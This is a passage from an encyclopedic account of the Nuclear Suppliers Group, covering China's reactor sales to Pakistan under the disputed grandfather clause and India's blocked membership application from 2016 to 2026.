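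The claim is weaker for Karachi 2 and 3 and Chashma 5. These are Hualong One reactors, a much larger design that CNNC first exported to Karachi. Pakistani officials told Hibbs in 2011 that they had wanted bigger units for Chashma 3 and 4, but China could not export its larger designs because they contained foreign intellectual property. A 2003 contract could hardly have ordered a reactor that China could not yet export. Only the 1986 agreement could cover these three reactors, and it applies equally to Chashma 3 and 4. Joshi predicted in 2011 that China would find it "extremely difficult" to claim that further reactors came under a pre-2004 deal.

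China has defended the later sales in general terms. In 2016, while China was building the Karachi reactors, foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying said that its cooperation with Pakistan was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and "in accordance with the NSG's principles". Hua did not explain how the grandfather clause applied to Karachi. China appears to have given no separate public justification for Chashma 5.

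### How the other members responded

Hibbs saw the first written confirmation of Chashma 3 and 4 in March 2010, on a CNNC subsidiary's display panel at a trade exhibition in Beijing. In June the US State Department said the sale appeared "to extend beyond cooperation that was grandfathered" and would need an exemption by consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *‘Pak-China civil nuclear deal to be okayed by NSG’* (2010).

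Several governments asked China about its plans at that month's plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand. Chinese officials read a short statement saying that all current and future trade would comply with China's NPT and NSG commitments. Hibbs and Perkovich (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers in New Zealand*, report that some members would have preferred China to make a grandfather claim, because that would have spared them a long debate and Chinese pressure on individual governments.

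Before the plenary, the United States had urged China to seek an exemption if it wanted to go ahead with the sale. A month later a senior State Department official, Vann Van Diepen, told Congress that Washington would vote against one, so China had little reason to ask. Van Diepen also acknowledged that the United States could not stop the sale if China proceeded without an exemption.

The IAEA considered safeguards for the reactors separately from the sale. On 8 March 2011 its board approved safeguards agreements for Chashma 3 and 4 without objection. The United States supported the agreements because inspections would help show that Pakistan was not diverting civilian material, but it maintained that the NSG was the right place to discuss the sale.

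At the June 2011 plenary in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, the United States and European governments again expressed concern and asked for more information. According to a diplomat quoted by the newspaper Dawn, China answered that its exempted agreement with Pakistan covered Chashma 3 and 4, and that it saw no need to do more. The diplomat thought that accepting the two reactors might be "a price worth paying" if China declared they were the last. The public statement after the meeting did not mention the reactors.

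Hibbs wrote in 2013 that some people still hoped for a bargain in which members would approve Chashma 3 and 4 in return for an end to the sales. By then another sale was in prospect. When it was announced, a State Department official said it too went beyond what the members had exempted, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go*. AFPC, a Washington think tank, warned that a second use of the clause would harm the NSG more than the first, which experts had hoped would be the only one.

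Patil attributes the lack of a formal response to the members' failure to agree on whether the clause applied. China could in any case have blocked a ruling against it with its own vote. The governments that objected also had other business with Beijing. *The Breach* (Hibbs, 2010) mentions North Korea, the value of China's currency and UN sanctions on Iran. Hibbs also argued against trying to expel China, because outside the group it would be freer to export sensitive technology.

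US nuclear trade with China continued despite the dispute. The 2015 assessment that called the sales inconsistent with China's commitments accompanied a new 30-year US-China nuclear cooperation agreement. As of May 2026, Washington still considered only the first two Chinese reactors consistent with China's NSG commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026).

### The case for the sales

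China and Pakistan say that the reactors are civilian plants under inspection and unconnected to Pakistan's weapons. Some Indian analysts cited by Joshi largely agree. They say that the arsenal depends on the Kahuta enrichment plant, the Khushab reactors and Pakistan's stock of uranium, and that Chashma adds little to it. This argument counters the fear that the reactors would produce bomb material, but the sales still do not satisfy the full-scope rule, because Pakistan keeps its weapons plants closed to inspectors.

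Pakistan also needed electricity. In 2010 it had less than 20,000 megawatts of generating capacity and was adding a million connections to the grid each year. Hibbs doubted that reactors would solve the problem, because new ones would take most of a decade and other measures could improve supply sooner. That was a fair criticism of Chashma 3 and 4, which are small and reached the grid only in the second half of the decade. But the Karachi units added far more capacity, and by November 2026 Pakistan's six reactors were producing about 17 per cent of its electricity.

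The political argument for the sales is parity with India. Pakistan began asking for a nuclear agreement like India's after the US-India announcement of July 2005, arguing that any benefit for India should also be open to Pakistan. Washington was reluctant, mainly because of A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology. China told the NSG in 2008 that it favoured the Indian exemption on the principle of "non-discrimination", according to Hibbs.

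Pakistan gained much less from the Chinese sales than India did from the waiver. The waiver opened India's civilian market to every NSG member, whereas Pakistan can buy reactors only from China. A Pakistani diplomat in Beijing told the Americans in 2006 that relying on one source of technology was dangerous. India had also made public commitments on testing and exports as part of a bargain that NSG members voted on, while China asked Pakistan for no comparable public commitments and the NSG never voted on the sales.

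*A Criteria-Based Approach to Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan* (Dalton, Hibbs and Perkovich, June 2011) proposed a way to bring the trade back under the group's rules. The NSG would set criteria by which any country without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civilian nuclear trade. If Pakistan met them, China could sell it reactors with the group's approval. A year earlier, Hibbs and Perkovich had suggested conditions for an exemption, including a declared moratorium on nuclear testing and Pakistani participation in talks to end the production of material for weapons.

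The plan depended on giving China a reason to cooperate. Dalton and colleagues proposed that foreign companies license modern reactor technology to China, so that it would see more profit in becoming a major exporter than in selling old designs to Pakistan. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 had led Beijing to review its own nuclear plans, and they thought this gave it an opportunity to pause.

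At a discussion that November, one Chinese expert replied that the United States should lead by example (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). Many in China objected to the special treatment of India. The incentive was also losing its value, because by late 2011 China was claiming full ownership of a 1,000-megawatt design that it could export without foreign consent. The NSG did not adopt the plan, and Chashma 3 and 4 went ahead without its conditions.

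### Did the India waiver cause the sales?

The US government's 2015 assessment said that China and Pakistan agreed on Chashma 3 and 4 "in response to" the US deal with India. The admission carries some weight because it was hardly in Washington's interest. Hibbs likewise wrote that Pakistan had been asking for the two reactors since 2004, and that China held back until other suppliers were preparing to sell to India.

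The waiver cannot have been the origin of the project. Pakistani newspapers were reporting a deal for new reactors by August 2006, two years before the waiver, and a Pakistani diplomat said then that "no one should be surprised" by one. The deal could still have been a reaction to the plan Bush and Singh announced in July 2005, but according to Joshi, China and Pakistan had by then been trying for several years to add to Chashma 1 and 2.

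Joshi also reports that Pakistan wanted to finalise the deal in 2006 and that China preferred to wait until it knew whether India would get its exemption. This fits Wang's denial that year and the agreement that followed the waiver. The waiver probably affected when China went ahead, and it made the sale easier to defend because the governments that objected had just made an exception for India. It is much less certain that China would have refused Pakistan indefinitely if the NSG had turned India down.

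The waiver does less to explain the later reactor sales. By 2013 CNNC had a large reactor design to sell abroad, and Hibbs judged that its managers cared far more about the world market than about one uncertain sale to Pakistan. The Karachi project was the company's first foreign order for the Hualong One.

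## India's blocked application for membership

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, eight years after the waiver opened nuclear trade to it. Pakistan applied a few days later, and the group has admitted neither country.

### What India would gain

The waiver gave India no vote on the guidelines. According to *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India is consulted about changes to help it carry them out. When the members tightened the rule on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011, India could only protest. Changes need consensus, so India could have blocked this one as a member, but it could not reverse the rule on its own by joining now.

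Membership would also protect the waiver. The members could in theory revoke it or rewrite its terms, and ORF (2016), a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, argued that India could prevent this as a member. The protection would be modest, since a friendly supplier can already block a joint cut-off of supplies and an Indian veto would not oblige any government to keep selling.

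The veto over new members may matter more, because India could use it to keep Pakistan out for good. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, reports that members worried about this. India also wanted a place for its companies in the international nuclear supply chain and the status of membership. One member's representative told Hibbs that India would put NSG membership at the top of its CV when seeking a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

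### Is NPT membership a condition?

The background paper that the IAEA circulated for the group in May 2026 lists five factors that members should consider, "among others", when a government applies. The applicant should:

- be able to supply items on the control lists, which includes items in transit;
- follow the guidelines;
- have a legally based system of export controls;
- belong to the NPT, a regional treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone, or "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement", comply fully with it and, "as appropriate", have full-scope safeguards;
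- support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery vehicles.

India has difficulty meeting the fourth factor. In 2011 the United States gave the members a paper titled "Food for Thought", which argued that the factors "are not mandatory criteria". *India, the NSG, and the Chinese Impasse* (2016), published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, relies on this paper to argue that India qualifies.

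The wording supports the American reading. Hibbs (2016) notes in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy for States Not Party to the NPT* that the group has never required a candidate to meet every factor, or any particular one. France helped found the NSG and belonged to it for years while outside the NPT.

NPT membership is formally only one of several factors in admitting a new member, but admitting India would break with the group's practice since 1992. All 48 members are now NPT parties, and each government that joined the group after France signed the treaty either belonged to the treaty already or had concluded a full-scope safeguards agreement. India has done neither. Because the group decides by consensus, any single member can also treat NPT membership as decisive.

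### From Obama's promise to the two applications

President Barack Obama promised on 8 November 2010 to support India's entry into the NSG and three other export control groups. NSG members discussed Indian membership at every plenary from 2011, and several urged Washington not to repeat the pressure it had used to win the waiver. India did not apply. ORF blames the Indian government of the time for this, and suggests that its troubled nuclear liability law may have deterred it.

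Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014, decided to apply before Obama left office. According to its foreign ministry, India applied on 12 May 2016, but *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball, 2016) gives the date as 15 May. On 3 June the US secretary of state, John Kerry, wrote to several doubtful governments asking them "not to block consensus on Indian admission". Britain, France and Russia also backed India.

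On 7 June China's ambassador in Vienna, Shi Zhongjun, wrote to the NSG's chair, Rafael Grossi of Argentina. Shi objected to any formal discussion of the applications, either at a special meeting in Vienna two days later or at the plenary in Seoul. He argued that the group had to discuss states outside the NPT in general before it could review any one of them.

Pakistan's application helped China make this argument. Michael Krepon, a US arms control specialist, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Club Membership* that no member except China, and possibly Turkey, seemed enthusiastic about admitting Pakistan. But with two applicants, a decision on India looked more like a precedent, and some members who did not object to India wanted to know what rule they would be setting.

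### The Seoul plenary

The main meetings took place on 23 and 24 June. India sent its foreign secretary, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, to lobby delegations in Seoul, though as a non-member it could not attend the meetings. Modi met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Tashkent on the 23rd and asked for support.

The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that China spent five hours that day resisting attempts to put India's candidacy on the agenda. By ORF's account, China gave way in the evening on condition that the plenary took no decision. China's chief negotiator, Wang Qun, denied that India's membership had ever been an agenda item. India's foreign ministry accepted that its candidacy was not formally on the agenda but said the application had been on the table. The two accounts are compatible, because the members held a three-hour discussion on states outside the NPT that was prompted by India's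 application.

In its closing statement, the group said it had discussed the "Technical, Legal and Political Aspects" of participation by such states and would continue to do so. Members also reaffirmed their support for the NPT as the cornerstone of nonproliferation.

### How many members supported India?

ORF divided the members into four camps. About 40 wanted to admit India at once. Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland wanted the group to announce India's entry and a set of membership criteria together. Ireland and New Zealand wanted the criteria first, followed by a finding that India met them. China said India must sign the NPT. South Africa moved between the Brazilian and Irish positions, and Turkey stayed neutral.

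Unnamed sources gave The Wire a slightly lower figure, saying that 38 members had backed India, about 30 of them by speaking in the debate, while seven or eight had called for a transparent and non-discriminatory process. The Wire reported that Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey had raised questions about process.

The figure of 47 came from Indian officials, who said that China stood alone against all the other members. It includes every government that had not rejected India outright, even those that wanted criteria first. India's foreign ministry defended this count by arguing that a government opposed to India's entry would not bother with questions of process. But a government can accept India in principle and still refuse to admit it until the group agrees on criteria, and because the group works by consensus, that refusal also blocks India's entry.

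The figure of 38 may itself overstate the support for India's application. Several NSG diplomats told Kimball that the June meetings had revealed widespread concern about a "politically based" decision. Some governments that publicly supported India joined China in asking for more consultations. Switzerland had assured Modi of its support earlier that month, then raised questions in Seoul.

These governments had their own reasons. One representative told Kimball that admitting India would force the group to reconsider what it meant by a nuclear-weapon state, a term on which the guidelines depend. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear power stations, had also resisted the waiver in 2008. Hibbs (2016) argued that a decision made for India alone would encourage members to support or oppose it for reasons unrelated to export controls, and would deepen many other countries' distrust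 of the group.

Major suppliers that supported India made a serious case that the NSG, which exists to control supply, could not stay effective with a country that can enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel outside it. One member estimated in 2011 that 110 countries could make dual-use goods on the group's list, and more than half of them were not members. But India had already promised to follow the guidelines, and Israel had done the same without joining, so the benefit of membership depended on how much more India would do as a member.

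### China's case

Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 21 June 2016 that the door was open to countries outside the NPT, but that members should first decide "whether the criteria should be changed". Wang took a harder line that month in an interview published by China's Foreign Ministry (2016), calling NPT membership "a mandatory standard" that China had not invented. He warned that repeated exceptions would make the nonproliferation system collapse, and asked how negotiators could have reached the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran without the treaty as a foundation.

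A discussion of criteria could end with India's admission, but a strict NPT requirement would keep India out, because the treaty would admit it only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and India will not give up its arsenal.

Indian critics replied that China was protecting Pakistan and holding back a rival. China's record gives this view considerable support. China had accepted the 2008 waiver although India was outside the NPT, and it was building reactors in Pakistan, which was also outside the treaty. Hibbs (2017) reports that by 2015 China was refusing to support India's entry while the United States opposed China's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group that controls missile exports. Washington objected to alleged Chinese missile-related exports to North Korea and Pakistan. This suggests that China was willing to bargain over India's entry and did not regard the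 NPT as an absolute bar.

Rivalry with India explains more of China's behaviour than loyalty to Pakistan does. The claim that China was acting for Pakistan is less convincing, at least if it means that China wanted Pakistan in the group. The NPT condition excludes both applicants, and Hibbs found that many members had concluded that China was not serious about admitting Pakistan. Keeping both out does Pakistan little harm, since it can buy Chinese reactors anyway, but it denies India the vote and the status of membership.

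This does not make the argument about the NPT false. Ireland and New Zealand took the treaty just as seriously and had no rivalry with India comparable to China's. Their position also helped China, which, as Krepon observed, dislikes standing alone.

### The search for a formula

Hibbs (2016) had proposed that members agree on benchmarks for applicants outside the NPT. Some would cover technical matters such as export controls, and others a country's nuclear security and its record on exports of sensitive technology. An applicant that fell short could make new commitments. Krepon wanted to ask more of both India and Pakistan, including that they sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and stop obstructing talks on a ban on producing bomb material.

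Neutral criteria might admit Pakistan, while criteria written around India's record would look like a second exemption. According to ORF, the governments that asked for criteria in Seoul understood that only India would meet them. Such criteria would have suited India, but they gave China no reason to agree.

After the Seoul meeting, the members asked Grossi, who was stepping down as chair, to consult each government. In December 2016 he circulated a draft listing nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. They included separating civilian from military nuclear facilities, accepting IAEA safeguards and an Additional Protocol on the civilian ones, and not testing nuclear weapons. India had already made similar commitments to obtain the waiver, so the draft would have required little more of it.

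Grossi also tried to address the fear that India, once admitted, would veto Pakistan's membership. Hibbs (2017) reports that India agreed in principle that, if admitted first, it would not block Pakistan's entry later. India gave up little by promising this, because Pakistan would still have needed the consent of the other members, few of whom wanted it in the group. China was being asked to let India in immediately in return for a chance that Pakistan would follow.

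Hibbs judged that by the end of 2016 the United States may have worn down almost all resistance except China's. China had become more opposed and had said so in public, which made it harder to back down. India's membership was still unsettled when Obama left office in January 2017.

### Entry into three other groups

India joined the other three groups Obama had named. It applied to the MTCR in 2015, failed at the first attempt and joined in June 2016, within days of the Seoul plenary. It joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, in December 2017, and the Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, in January 2018.

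All three groups decide by consensus, and China belongs to none of them. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland belong to all three and did not keep India out. This suggests that China's membership of the NSG largely explains why India was blocked there, but the comparison is imperfect because India's position outside the NPT was central only to the NSG's work. The Australia Group deals with weapons that India has renounced by treaty, and the MTCR had long avoided fixed membership criteria. Hibbs notes that the MTCR admitted Brazil, South Korea and Ukraine without making them abandon their offensive missile programmes.

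India's entry into the MTCR also gave it a veto over China's admission. India could in theory accept China into the MTCR in return for China accepting India into the NSG, although the United States would also have to agree.

### The application in 2026

India's government told parliament on 31 July 2025 that the group was still considering the application. Its answer, published by the Department of Atomic Energy as *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025), said that no member explicitly opposed India and that the objections were procedural, "ostensibly" because India was outside the NPT. India had no plan to sign the treaty in order to join. The answer acknowledged that India had no access to the group's internal discussions, so its account of other governments' views was second-hand.

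The plenary in Cape Town had ended six days earlier. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), published by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, mentions neither India nor the admission of states outside the NPT, whereas the Seoul statement had at least promised more discussion. The background paper of May 2026 says that the group remains open to new suppliers, but it keeps the NPT among the factors considered for admission.

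India continues to collect endorsements. When Modi visited Slovakia in June 2026, the two governments said in a joint statement that Slovakia "reaffirmed its constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The phrase is friendly but does not explicitly promise to vote for India. Such a promise would not have changed much, since Slovakia was not among the governments reported as holding out in 2016.

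Relations between India and China have improved since October 2024, when they settled a dispute over border patrols, but there is no public sign that Beijing has changed its position on the NSG. In January 2026, *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, from the Indian military think tank CAPSS, still listed "persistent opposition from China and select European states" among the obstacles to membership. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* also describes China as still opposed, and warns that Indian and Pakistani media often carry conflicting stories about the bid. In 2022, for example, Indian outlets suggested that Beijing was moving towards supporting it.

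The delay has not stopped India from buying fuel. In July 2026 Australia agreed to sell it uranium, ending what Dutta (2026) describes in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* as a 12-year wait. India did not need to be a member because the waiver already permitted the sale.

### The group's work since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put Russia at odds with many other members, which has made it harder for the group to agree on public statements. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, report that several times since 2022 the members could not agree on a statement after the plenary, although these statements are mostly repetitive. Some chairs have posted their own information on the group's website instead.

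China has also criticised export controls outside of the group's meetings. It sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 on access to technology for peaceful uses, which gave developing countries a forum to object to supplier groups. Maletta and colleagues consider China the NSG member that has been closest to these critics in recent years.

Technical work has continued nonetheless. The members agreed on changes to the trigger list and the dual-use list after the plenaries of 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, delivered on behalf of the NSG's chair at that year's NPT review conference. In 2024 they completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and concluded that the relevant guideline needed no change. They also held a workshop with nuclear companies that year and a seminar in 2025 for African governments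 that follow the guidelines or are considering doing so.

The chair has an interest in presenting the group as healthy, but the IAEA publishes the revised lists, so anyone can confirm the changes. Each change needed the consent of Russia, China and the United States. Specialists in a technical group prepare the proposals before the plenary sees them. Every member benefits from not having to track new technology alone, and Maletta and colleagues judge that governments with small export control offices probably could not do this work by themselves.

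The members also continue to report their approved exports to India at the group's regular meetings, as the waiver requires.
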